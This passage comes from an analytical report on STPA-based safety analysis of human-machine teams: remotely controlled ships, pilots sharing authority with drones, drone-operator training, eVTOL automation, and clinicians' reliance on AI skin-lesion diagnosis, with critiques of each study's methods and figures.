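The 64 questions may be more useful to a design team than their number suggests. The team can answer some by making a decision, such as who checks a plan before execution. Others require an experiment, since no diagram can show which alert an operator will notice during a busy mission. STPA can identify the situations to test in a simulator, where the team can observe how people behave.

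### Remotely controlled ships

In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar analysis for ships that have a small crew on board but can also be navigated remotely. These ships have the second of the four degrees of autonomy defined by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. The five experts who helped to identify the hazards, UCAs and causes were four academics and a former ship's officer now working in academia.

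In the control structure, a remote operation centre sends commands to the operator. The operator enters commands into an interface, which passes them to the ship's control system. That system directs the propulsion and steering machinery. Sensor readings return by the same route. The operator also reports to the centre and exchanges information with nearby ships by radio.

Unlike the drones' fleet controller, the ship's system monitors its operator. It can raise an alarm when the operator seems tired or breaks an operating rule, and three of the UCAs concern its failure to detect fatigue or rule violations correctly or in time.

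The operator's location is less clear. The operator receives the centre's commands over a ship-to-shore link, which suggests someone on board, but Zhang and colleagues later refer to onshore operators. The two locations need different loss scenarios because only an operator on the bridge can look out of the window when a display freezes.

The analysis lists 10 control actions, 14 feedback channels and 27 UCAs, 13 for the operator and 14 for the ship's system. In the central UCAs, the ship needs to change how it is sailing, and the operator gives no command, gives the wrong one, gives the right one too early or too late, or stops it too soon. The ship's system can fail in the same four ways when it commands the machinery. Duration matters here, unlike in the drone study, because a command to turn or slow down has to last long enough to work. Other UCAs cover radio messages to nearby ships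 that are missing, misleading, mistimed or cut short.

These entries are hard to turn into useful constraints because "a situation requiring a change" only restates that the operator should have acted. A more specific context might be "when a crossing ship will pass closer than the minimum safe distance". A designer could then work out what the operator must see and how early.

Eight of the 27 entries describe information that a controller fails to receive or process properly, such as engine readings that reach an operator too late, rather than control actions. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that feedback mechanisms do not directly constitute UCAs. Another seven entries concern status reports to the shore, which they also describe as feedback. These problems belong in the loss scenarios, and the total of 27 can't be compared with a total from an analysis that counted only commands.

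### An informal ranking of the ship's risks

The ship study contains no numerical ranking, but Zhang and colleagues single out three UCAs as particularly concerning: failing to control the ship, overriding the automation at the wrong time, and misinterpreting combined sensor data. Only the first matches the table entry they cite for it. The entry they cite for the override describes a command that stops too soon, and the one for misinterpretation describes information that never reached the operator.

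They also name what they say are the three most common causes of high-risk UCAs: an operator in poor physical or mental condition, unclear division of tasks within the team, and an interface that has physically failed or been maliciously damaged. They don't report how often any of these causes appeared, so nobody outside the expert panel can check the choice, though it may be sound. A shipping company could use the list to start a discussion, but not to decide how to divide its safety budget.

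Like other STPA analyses, the ship study gives no probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues call for field data and simulation to estimate them. Both the ship and drone studies analyzed designs, and neither measured whether its recommendations prevented accidents. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare operators using a system with the recommended changes to operators using one without them. They could reasonably start by counting late approvals or near-collisions in a simulator, since real accidents are too rare to count quickly.

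### What a taxonomy of human error adds

Zhang and colleagues combined STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) because they consider STPA weak on the human and organisational causes of unsafe actions. HFACS sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. In the combined method, analysts classify each UCA as an unsafe act, then look for its causes at the other three levels.

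In one example, an operator gives a collision-avoidance command too late. The analysts first classify this as a lapse in decision-making, then find that a cluttered interface and too much information had weakened the operator's grasp of the situation. At the level of supervision, they find too little simulator training and too little monitoring of workload. They also find that the organisation had put the volume of work ahead of the centre's design and fatigue management.

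In this example, HFACS requires analysts to look beyond the operator. After finding a late command and a distracted person, they still have two levels to fill in. This helps when a team's control structure contains no managers, as in the ship study.

STPA can find those causes without a taxonomy, however. The *STPA Handbook* counts managers who assign priorities and airlines that issue operating procedures as controllers. If the ship diagram included the manager of the operation centre, the analysis could contain a UCA such as "manager assigns another ship to an operator who is already handling a close encounter". Unlike the HFACS entry "inadequate supervisory oversight", this UCA names who acts and when the action is dangerous, so analysts can turn it into a constraint on the manager.

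HFACS also rests on a different accident model, James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident occurs when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. STAMP was a response to models of this kind. Zhang and colleagues write that HFACS explains why an unsafe interaction occurred, but in reviewing an earlier rail study they call its approach to human error descriptive rather than explanatory. The second description fits their own results better. For example, "Operator exhibits limited situational awareness" means roughly that the operator's mental model was wrong, and an STPA analyst would still have to find out why.

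The taxonomy can shift blame back to the operator, depending on how analysts use it. The worked example moves from the operator to the organisation's priorities, but the results focus more on the operator. Eight of the study's 42 causal factors came from HFACS. Six of these are conditions behind the unsafe act, one concerns supervision and one concerns the organisation. Four of the eight describe the operator: poor condition, limited awareness, lack of skill and information overload.

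The last of these shows how much the wording matters. The STPA part of the same study had already listed a factor in which too many signals in the interface confuse operators or delay their decisions, and the HFACS part added "operator experiences information overload". Both describe the same event, but the first suggests redesigning the interface, while the second could equally suggest training the operator or choosing a different one. Lack of experience also appears in both parts.

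Zhang and colleagues write that organisational policies need as much attention as technical reliability, but they attribute human operators' UCAs mainly to cognitive errors and call better training and awareness critical. It would be useful to check that conclusion by asking, as France and Thomas do, why an unsafe action seemed appropriate at the time. For example, if an operator turned late because the display showed the other ship's old position, the display needs repair.

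## Pilots and uncrewed aircraft that share authority

In the drone study, one operator approved or denied plans and the software carried them out, so it was clear who made each decision. Aircraft designers now want teams in which this is less clear because the pilot of a crewed aircraft and the software of an uncrewed one might both be able to act on the same task, hand it to each other, or swap the lead partway through a mission. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts such teams with an ordinary autopilot, which a pilot sets, supervises and takes over from when necessary. The new designs borrow from how human crews work together, and few are in service.

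### Why one control action at a time is not enough

Analysts normally look for UCAs one control action at a time. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes the usual practice of making a separate table of contexts for each action. In a team, this practice can miss actions that are safe alone but dangerous together.

Take an invented example. A pilot flies with a drone as a wingman, and either the pilot or the drone's own software can command the drone to turn left or right. Another aircraft approaches the drone head-on, and a turn in either direction would avoid it. An analyst who takes the controllers separately would write two UCAs:

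- Pilot does not command a turn when another aircraft is on a collision course with the drone.
- Software does not command a turn when another aircraft is on a collision course with the drone.

Inverting the unsafe control actions gives two constraints: the pilot must command a turn, and so must the software. The drone can still hit the other aircraft even if both controllers obey. If the pilot commands a left turn while the software commands a right turn, the commands may cancel out and leave the drone flying straight ahead.

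An analyst can find this conflict with STPA, because the context of a UCA can include what another controller is doing, as in "pilot commands a left turn when the software has already commanded a right turn". Kopeikin and colleagues call STPA powerful but say it needs more guidance for collaboration. A careful analyst would probably notice a conflict between two actions unaided, but when a dozen actions are spread over a pilot and several drones, finding it depends on someone happening to think of the right pair.

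### Nine ways in which controllers collaborate

Kopeikin's MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extends STPA to make that search systematic. The extension, STPA-Teaming, changes the last three of STPA's four steps. In step two, analysts add nine "collaborative control dynamics" to the control structure. In step three, they look for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as single unsafe actions. In step four, they check whether the dynamics could cause each combination.

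The table describes the nine dynamics, with illustrative examples.

| Dynamic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' process models agree | Pilot and drone have the same list of areas still to search |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange their actions directly with each other | Two drones settle which one crosses a valley first |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller completes part of another's control loop | The drone observes the result of the pilot's action and reports it |
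| Shared authority | More than one controller can give the same control action | Pilot and software can both turn the drone |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a control action to another | The pilot gives steering back to the software |
| Dynamic authority | What each controller may do changes during the mission | The software may choose its own route only in certain areas |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | A second pilot takes over as leader |
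| Dynamic membership | Controllers or vehicles join or leave | Another drone arrives halfway through |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A hill blocks the radio |

The same framework describes a team's structure along seven dimensions. One is whether the controllers exchange messages, only observe each other, or have to predict what the other will do. Another is whether engineers designed the controllers together or the controllers first meet in the field.

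Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. On average, designs not yet in service had more of the nine dynamics than those already flying. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent all systems. Most of the examples came from the literature on teaming, which is more likely to include elaborate proposals. Even so, the sample includes planned systems with all nine dynamics, and accident records from today's aircraft may contain little information about them.

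### Counting the combinations

Analysts using STPA-Teaming look for four kinds of problems with authority. A gap occurs when nobody gives an action that the situation requires. An overlap occurs when several controllers act and their commands conflict or add up. A transfer problem occurs during a handover, when both controllers or neither may have control. The NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth, a mismatch, as a case where one agent has the authority to perform an activity but another is responsible for its outcome.

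To find these, the analyst lists what every controller might do at once. In the drone example, the pilot either commands or doesn't command a left turn, and either commands or doesn't command a right turn. The software has the same choices. That makes four yes-or-no choices and

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

combinations. In general, *n* controllers that can each give *m* actions produce 2 to the power *nm* combinations. A pilot with four drones and four shared actions would have 2 to the power 20, or just over a million, and each one can be safe in some contexts and unsafe in others.

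Kopeikin's algorithm uses abstraction and automates part of the search. An analyst can start with what the team as a whole does, rather than with who does what. The 16 combinations then fall into four groups.

| What the team commands | Combinations in the group | Result with an aircraft approaching head-on |
|---|---|---|
| No turn | 1 | Hazard |
| Left only | 3 | The drone avoids the other aircraft |
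| Right only | 3 | The drone avoids the other aircraft |
| Left and right | 9 | Hazard |

"Left only" contains three combinations because the command may come from the pilot, the software or both. "Left and right" contains nine because each of its two commands has the same three possibilities.

Only the two hazardous groups need more detail at this point. In seven of the nine combinations in the last group, at least one controller commands left and right simultaneously. If the design accepts only one turn at a time from each controller, the analyst can drop those seven. Three combinations remain out of 16:

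- Neither the pilot nor the software commands a turn.
- The pilot commands left and the software commands right.
- The pilot commands right and the software commands left.

For the pilot with four drones, starting with the team would reduce the million combinations to 16 groups, because someone on the team either gives or doesn't give each of the four actions.

Pruning the groups that look safe saves the most work, but it can also remove a hazard from the analysis. If the pilot and the software both command a 30-degree left turn and the drone adds them together, it turns 60 degrees, perhaps towards a hillside. The "left only" group hides this overlap. Neogi and colleagues note that refining the analysis exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would conceal, so an analyst needs to decide how much detail to restore before declaring a group safe. They describe the whole procedure as enumerating,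 refining, pruning and prioritising.

### The pilot reverses a safe turn

Suppose the software detects the approaching aircraft first and turns the drone right. The pilot's display shows the drone's heading a few seconds late, so the drone seems not to have reacted. The pilot commands a left turn, which overrides the software because the design gives the pilot's commands priority. A left turn would have been safe before the software turned the drone right, but now it swings the drone back into the other aircraft's path.

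The table of 16 doesn't show this properly because it records which commands the controllers give but not their order. Kopeikin and colleagues add a second list of eight orderings for two controllers and two actions. In one of them, one controller starts an action before the other starts a different action. Here the dangerous ordering is "software starts a right turn before pilot starts a left turn".

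In step four, the analyst works out how the controllers could have produced the combination, then looks for causes within each controller, in how they collaborate, and in the rest of the control loop. The search of the rest of the loop is much the same as in ordinary STPA. In this case, the pilot had a false belief about the drone, the software did not announce its turn, and the display was slow.

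Requiring the software to alert the pilot as soon as it starts a turn would address the second cause and make the first less likely. A stricter constraint would make the software block any reversal until the other aircraft has passed. That would prevent this wrong override, but it would also stop a pilot from reversing the turn after seeing a third aircraft on the right that the drone's sensors had missed. Which constraint is safer depends on how often each controller has the better information.

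### Each waits for the other

Suppose the pilot had taken over the drone's steering a minute earlier to look at something on the ground, then let go of the controls, believing that this returned authority to the software. But the software needs an explicit handover message, so its process model still has the pilot in control. When the other aircraft appears, the software doesn't turn the drone, and neither does the pilot, who expects the software to do it.

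Ordinary STPA would have listed both omissions, but in separate tables. Analysts could then look for two sets of causes, such as a distracted pilot and a faulty sensor, and recommend better training and a better sensor. Neither would help, because the pilot is paying attention and the sensor is working. The combined entry, "neither commands a turn", points analysts towards the unclear handover, which explains both omissions. A suitable constraint is that a controller must keep its authority until the other has acknowledged taking it.

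Designers might also add a software backup that turns the drone whenever a collision is ten seconds away and nobody has acted. This prevents inaction, but the backup can conflict with the pilot. A pilot who reacts at the last moment may command left just as the backup commands right, which is the combination the drone has to avoid. The backup therefore needs a rule for which command the drone follows.

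### The crewed-uncrewed case study

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed aircraft, where the pilot and the drones' software shared mission tasks. The analysis produced causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts find such factors by linking each unsafe combination to one or more of the nine dynamics and then refining it. Neogi co-wrote the 2023 paper on the framework, so this assessment is not independent.

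The result shows that the extra steps can find new factors, but it is weaker evidence that the steps are the reason they were found. Kopeikin both developed the method and applied it, and the thesis summary gives no count of the new factors and does not describe the comparison as blind. A second analysis may find more than the first simply because more time has been spent on the system, especially if the analyst can read the earlier list. To separate these effects, two groups of equally experienced analysts could study the same system for the same number of hours, one with STPA and one with STPA-Teaming, without seeing earlier results. The comparison would also have to count what each group missed, since analysts who spend time on combinations have less left for ordinary failures.

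At least one other person has used STPA-Teaming. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop (2024) applied it and STPA to an early design for laser links between aircraft. These links have strict pointing and line-of-sight requirements, so aircraft must coordinate continuously to maintain them. The loss was a failed mission after communication broke down. Bishop found scenarios caused by poor coordination, as well as by failed components and unsafe decisions within a single controller. This is some evidence that STPA-Teaming works outside its first case study, though Leveson supervised both theses and Bishop did not compare the results with an independent analysis.

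### STPA-Coordination and the Norwegian drone trainees

STPA-Coordination, a separate extension from 2017, has analysts examine nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These differ from Kopeikin's nine dynamics, which describe how a team is arranged and how the arrangement changes. In the example of the drone that nobody turns, an analyst using STPA-Teaming would start with the missing command and work back to the handover. An analyst using STPA-Coordination would check whether the pilot and the software have a common understanding of who has authority, and then work out which command might go missing. Both can reach the same loss scenario. Checking the elements takes less enumeration, but it doesn't produce a list of combinations that would show what the analyst has skipped.

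Pennington, Johnson and colleagues applied the method to human-autonomy teams in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025). Stensrud and colleagues, who built on that work, write that earlier applications included air combat and helped to model how people and AI agents interact. Their 2026 paper includes records of people working with real drones, which the crewed-uncrewed case study lacks.

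The records came from the Norwegian certification course, whose trainees alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and studied the drones' imagery, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The analysis concentrated on two practice sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the trainees completed the other in low cloud and poor visibility. Stensrud and colleagues had voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefs.

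The trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message from their partner was an order or a suggestion, particularly when they were switching roles, so tasks started late. In Kopeikin's terms, this is a problem of dynamic hierarchy, and it occurred between two people, before any disagreement with the software. The trainees were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task, even though the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link dropped or a battery ran low.

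Stensrud and colleagues propose that the display show the status of each task and who has authority to give commands in each role. They also recommend training with scenarios in which an opponent changes its behaviour. Both proposals follow sensibly from what the observers saw. The claim that STPA-Coordination gave "a level of analytical completeness" beyond ad-hoc methods is harder to accept, because the study includes no ad-hoc analysis for comparison.

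The study also cannot show whether the analysis would have predicted the coordination problems, because observers had already recorded them and the researchers chose the method in response. The analysis organised these known problems and linked them to design changes. A researcher could test whether it predicts problems by completing the analysis before the next course begins and then counting how many of the trainees' difficulties it had listed.

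### What NASA says is still unknown

Even with a complete list of unsafe combinations, designers still have to decide who should do what. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) uses STPA to identify the control responsibilities an aircraft needs, then compares ways of dividing them between the pilot and the automation. This lets a team consider safety before choosing a division. But the comparison depends on knowing how well a pilot would perform under each division.

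Neogi and colleagues argue that this knowledge is scarce. They studied eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off vertically, which companies want to fly over cities with one pilot or none. Designers have little research to help them predict what happens when they change the pilot's role, especially in situations that nobody planned for. The paper identifies a shortage of data on how people succeed, as opposed to how they make errors, and a poor understanding of which divisions of work help them recover from surprises.

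Neogi and colleagues cite an earlier US aviation report on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. So in about a quarter of all the incidents, pilots dealt with a malfunction without written instructions. A new division of work could remove the awareness or practice that let them do this, and a UCA table would show the loss only if an analyst had foreseen the malfunction.

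A pilot with the authority to intervene may still be unable to do so effectively. Neogi and colleagues write that it is unclear what a pilot could do if the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed catastrophically. An analyst who records "pilot takes over" as the safeguard would need to show that the pilot has the time, information and skill to do so.

Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State University tested another common safeguard, monitoring, by simulating a day of cookie deliveries by drone in which five vehicles made 60 flights. One vehicle had a worn battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. Whenever one agent had authority for a task and another was responsible for the result, the simulation could add a check by the responsible agent. The group tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the battery problem perfectly.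 Accuracy depended heavily on who had which information and when they checked. The checks also added to everyone's workload, and when workload rose, agents delayed the checks until it was too late.

The agents were computer models, so the results don't give error rates for people. They do show why "the responsible agent must monitor the other" is too vague a constraint for a mismatch of authority. It needs to specify what information the monitor receives and the deadline for the check. Neogi and colleagues add that skipped checks usually go unnoticed when nothing else goes wrong, so a team can lose this safeguard long before an accident reveals it. They also caution against concluding that people are simply bad at monitoring. The 1951 report often cited for this view found that humans are poor *passive* monitors, and they may do better if the design gives them something to do.

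The division of work between pilot and software is harder to track when the software learns. In another NASA-sponsored project, a team led by Collins Aerospace trained an automated co-pilot to learn when a pilot wanted alerts about position errors during landing. False alarms fell when the software could learn separate preferences for different errors and phases of flight. The training used scripted responses in place of a live pilot, and the learned alert thresholds depended on the starting values. Two pilots could therefore end up with co-pilots that stay silent in different situations. A pilot who switches between them might take silence to mean that the sensors agree, when the software has instead learned from another pilot's preferences not to give that alert.

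Neogi and colleagues expect that some hazards will appear only in service, whatever method analysts use. They recommend introducing the new aircraft in stages, starting with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk stand to gain most from the flights. Operators would collect data throughout to detect problems before they lead to losses. For shared authority, useful records would include how long each handover leaves nobody in control and how often the pilot and the software give opposing commands, since both can happen many times without causing an accident.

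## Clinicians using AI-supported diagnosis

In AI-supported diagnosis, the AI system normally offers an opinion and the clinician decides. The clinician can accept a wrong opinion or dismiss a right one. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to look for ways to prevent both errors. They analysed software that examines medical data, proposes a diagnosis and explains it, then designed a screen to address the problems they found. Their test case was software that labels magnified images of skin as showing a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

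### Losses, hazards and control actions

Hagiwara and colleagues start from four losses:

- **L-1:** a patient is harmed
- **L-2:** a decision about treatment is wrong or comes too late
- **L-3:** clinicians stop trusting the AI system
- **L-4:** diagnoses are wrong or can't be relied on

They then list five hazards and turn each into a system-level constraint. One hazard is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

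| Hazard | Losses | System-level constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Clinician relies too heavily on the AI system | L-1, L-2, L-3 | Clinician must not rely too heavily on the AI system |
| H-2: Algorithm aversion | L-1, L-2, L-4 | Clinician must avoid algorithm aversion |
| H-3: AI system gives inconsistent or unclear explanations | L-2, L-3, L-4 | AI system must explain its outputs consistently and clearly |
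| H-4: Communication breaks down between clinician and AI system | All four | Communication must be seamless and clear |
| H-5: Clinician's understanding and the AI system's output do not match | All four | Clinician's understanding must align with the output |

The control structure contains the clinician, the AI system and an explanation module inside the AI system. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear only as background. There are five control actions:

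- AI system provides a diagnosis.
- Clinician asks the AI system for clarification.
- Explanation module explains the diagnosis.
- Clinician verifies the diagnosis.
- Clinician makes the final decision, using the output and their own expertise.

Hagiwara and colleagues treat "provides a diagnosis" as a control action, so the AI system has its own unsafe control actions (UCAs), unlike the drones' fleet controller. One covers incorrect or misleading diagnoses. But they leave data quality and algorithm failures out of scope, so they don't examine why the software would get a diagnosis wrong.

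The diagram also leaves out the hospital. If managers give a radiologist too many scans to check in a shift, a better screen may not help much. STPA can cover a wider system. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the health IT of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

The analysis produced 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. Hagiwara and colleagues sort the scenarios' causes into algorithmic limits, computing resources, interface gaps and clinicians' trust, and concentrate on the last two. A clinician who doubts the software can also order a biopsy or ask a colleague, but neither is among the five control actions, so their claim that the scenarios cover "the full space of human-AI interaction failures" in this workflow is too strong.

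They condense the results into six design guidelines:

- **G1:** Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
- **G2:** Show the system's status and how reliable its output is.
- **G3:** Let clinicians ask for more explanation.
- **G4:** Encourage calibrated trust and reflection.
- **G5:** Keep the outputs of different explanation methods consistent, and point out discrepancies.
- **G6:** Keep mental load low.

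### Two chains from an unsafe action to the screen

Analysts can use STPA's labels to trace a concern about over-trust or algorithm aversion to a feature on the screen.

| Step | Over-trust | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: relies too heavily | H-2: algorithm aversion |
| UCA | UCA-11: clinician relies on the output without verifying the reasoning or considering alternatives | UCA-12: clinician disregards the AI system's recommendations entirely |
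| Guideline | G4: calibrated trust and reflection | G4: calibrated trust and reflection |
| Screen features | Reflection prompts, verification reminders, cues for shared decisions | The same |

Both chains end at the same features, but correcting the two errors requires opposite changes in behaviour. A reminder to verify the diagnosis, shown just before the clinician accepts it, may cause wrong overrides, like the forced second look in the sepsis example. To counter aversion, the reminder would have to appear when the clinician is about to reject a diagnosis. A designer therefore needs two prompts with different triggers, a requirement missing from G4.

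The UCAs also don't state the context in which the action is unsafe. Accepting a correct diagnosis without checking it does not harm that patient, and a clinician should disregard a wrong one. A complete UCA would be "clinician records the lesion as harmless when it is a melanoma", and over-trust would be one possible cause of it.

The traceability is also incomplete, because the table that links guidelines to UCAs omits one of the 12, UCA-1. An engineer could not use the table to find which feature prevents UCA-1.

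### Checking the hazards against the *STPA Handbook*

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system. The *STPA Handbook* gives "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that analysts mistake for a hazard. Clinicians' overreliance on the AI system is the same kind of cause, and so is algorithm aversion. Unclear explanations are a fault in one component, so they are not a hazard either.

Naming causes this early, in the list of hazards, makes other causes easy to miss. Suppose a nurse attaches an image of a melanoma to the wrong patient's record. The software labels the image correctly and gives a clear explanation, and the clinician checks the explanation and agrees. The patient with the melanoma still goes home untreated, and no hazard on the list clearly describes what went wrong.

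The wording is also circular, because "too heavily" can only mean more heavily than is safe. A hazard description that contains the word "unsafe" has the same fault.

Some of the losses are questionable too. Losing clinicians' trust is bad if the software deserves that trust, but distrust of faulty software protects patients. Inaccurate diagnoses would work better as a hazard than as a loss, because designers can influence them and they lead to harm. The list also doesn't link H-1 to inaccurate diagnoses, although they are the most obvious result of relying too heavily on an AI system.

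The constraint for H-5 could cause harm if a designer took it literally, because it requires the clinician's understanding to align with the AI system's output even when the output is wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues presumably mean that clinicians should understand the output, not that they should believe it.

The study deliberately covers only the interaction between clinician and software, which is legitimate because analysts may draw the system boundary where they like. Within that boundary, over-reliance might count as a state of the whole system, but it would still have to be a state that somebody can recognise.

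### Rewriting a constraint so that it can be checked

The constraint that clinicians do "not rely too heavily" on the AI system can't be checked as written, and neither can the hazard it came from. An inspector might count how often clinicians accept the system's diagnoses, but an acceptance rate of 95% looks too high if the system is right 70% of the time and reasonable if it is right 95% of the time. Even in the second case, clinicians might be accepting all the wrong diagnoses and rejecting some right ones, which the acceptance rate wouldn't show.

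A better version starts with a hazard that describes an outcome of the diagnostic process: *a patient's melanoma is on record as harmless*. Inverting it gives the system-level constraint that the process must not record a melanoma as harmless. The opposite error, treating a harmless mole as a melanoma, needs its own hazard and constraint.

Thomas provides templates for the next level down. A controller must, or must not, give a command under a stated condition, or must give it within a stated time. Applied to over-trust, they could produce constraints like these:

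| Constraint | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Clinician must not record a lesion as harmless when it is a melanoma | Compare the records with biopsies and later diagnoses |
| Interface must not show the AI system's diagnosis until the clinician has recorded one | Inspect the software and its time stamps |
| When the AI system wrongly calls a melanoma harmless, clinicians must still record it as suspicious in at least X% of test cases | Run a test with images whose diagnosis is known |

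The last row is the closest replacement for "must not rely too heavily". It limits *m*, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept. Before choosing X, the hospital should find out how many of the same melanomas its clinicians recognise without the software. If they would miss a third without it, missing a third with it is not a sign of over-trust.

The test also needs a matching limit on *w*, the share of correct outputs that clinicians override. Otherwise, clinicians could pass it by ignoring the software.

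Clinicians need more than the right attitude to meet either limit. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Clinicians who are only told not to over-rely on the AI are in that position.

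### Explanation agreement as a warning signal

The most original feature of the proposed screen is an agreement score. The software uses several methods to explain the same diagnosis, and the score measures how similar the explanations are. If they differ, the clinician should look more carefully.

Hagiwara and colleagues tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They compared two pairs of explanation methods.

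One pair, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, produces heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. The researchers kept only the pixels above a fixed threshold on each map, then divided the number of pixels that both maps marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Identical maps score 1 and maps with nothing in common score 0. For example, if each map marks 1,000 pixels and 230 of these are the same, the score is

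230 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 230) = 0.13

which was also the mean across the 40 images.

The other pair, based on TCAV and SHAP, scores concepts, such as an irregular border or an unusual colour, instead of pixels. Each method gives every concept a number, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two resulting lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when the proportions are identical, 0 when the lists have nothing in common, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The mean similarity was 0.70.

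Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that the concept-based explanations are more consistent than the heat maps, but the scores don't support this because they are on different scales. If one concept-based method gives all its weight to the border, (1, 0), and another weights border and colour equally, (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though they disagree about whether colour mattered at all. If one heat map marks 200 pixels, all inside a 1,000-pixel patch marked by another, the maps agree on the location but their overlap score is only 0.2. Grad-CAM tends to mark broad patches and integrated gradients scattered pixels, so a low score may reflect the methods and reveal little about the mole.

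The threshold is also a problem. Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement, but the heat-map scores have a mean of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five must fall below the threshold. A warning that appears on nearly every image doesn't help clinicians decide which images need a closer look, and they would probably learn to dismiss it.

In the paper's own example, the software labels an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma with high confidence, and the heat maps' agreement score of 0.363 is supposed to prompt the clinician to review the result. But 0.363 is nearly three times the average. If designers adjusted the warning to pick out only unusually low scores, it would miss this mistake.

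The most useful test would check whether the software makes more mistakes on images with low agreement between explanation methods. Hagiwara and colleagues inspected those images and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns, but they don't report error rates for high and low agreement. Forty images would be too few for this comparison anyway, since software that is right 90% of the time would make only about four mistakes. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree when explaining a wrong diagnosis and disagree when explaining a correct one.

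Under G5, explanations should be consistent, partly because discrepancies make clinicians doubt the software. But the agreement score is useful only if it makes them doubt the software at the right moments. A designer could satisfy this part of G5 by choosing two methods that always agree, but the score would then never warn clinicians.

No clinician took part in the study, so it doesn't show that the screen calibrates anyone's trust. Hagiwara and colleagues plan user studies. They recognise that the screen could cause some of the errors it is meant to prevent, for instance if clinicians read only a language model's short summary and skip the explanations behind it. Other researchers have already tested some of the ideas behind the screen on working doctors.

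### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same task. The researchers showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions each. For each one, the dermatologists rated the lesion from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI system's rating, and could then change their own. They knew the AI system was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five images.

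The advice raised the share of right answers only slightly, from 63.9% to 64.9%. A dermatologist who always copied the AI system would have scored 79%. The final answers break down as follows.

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 2,986 | 490 |
| Final answer wrong | 1,251 | 625 |

These counts give real values for the formula used in the sepsis example. The AI system was wrong in 20.8% of cases (*e*). The dermatologists ended up wrong in 56% of those cases (*m*) and in 30% of the cases where the AI system was right (*w*). Two thirds of the final errors occurred in cases where the AI system was right.

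The value of *m* overstates over-trust. In 543 of the 625 cases, the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the advice. When dermatologists started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they switched to a wrong answer in only 82 of 569 cases (14%). When they started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, they corrected their answer in just 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

This looks like algorithm aversion, but the experiment can't confirm it because people often stick to a first answer whoever advises them, and there was no comparison group with advice from a human colleague. The scoring also exaggerates the effect, because a rating in the middle fifth of the scale counted as wrong even if the dermatologist had moved towards the right answer. The task also included no patient history, and mistakes had no consequences.

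An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite pattern. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% and very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

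The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and knew to expect errors. The radiologists had just watched the product get ten cases right in a row. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume over-trust is the main danger. Verification reminders for doctors like those in Küper's study would address the smaller part of the problem.

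### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

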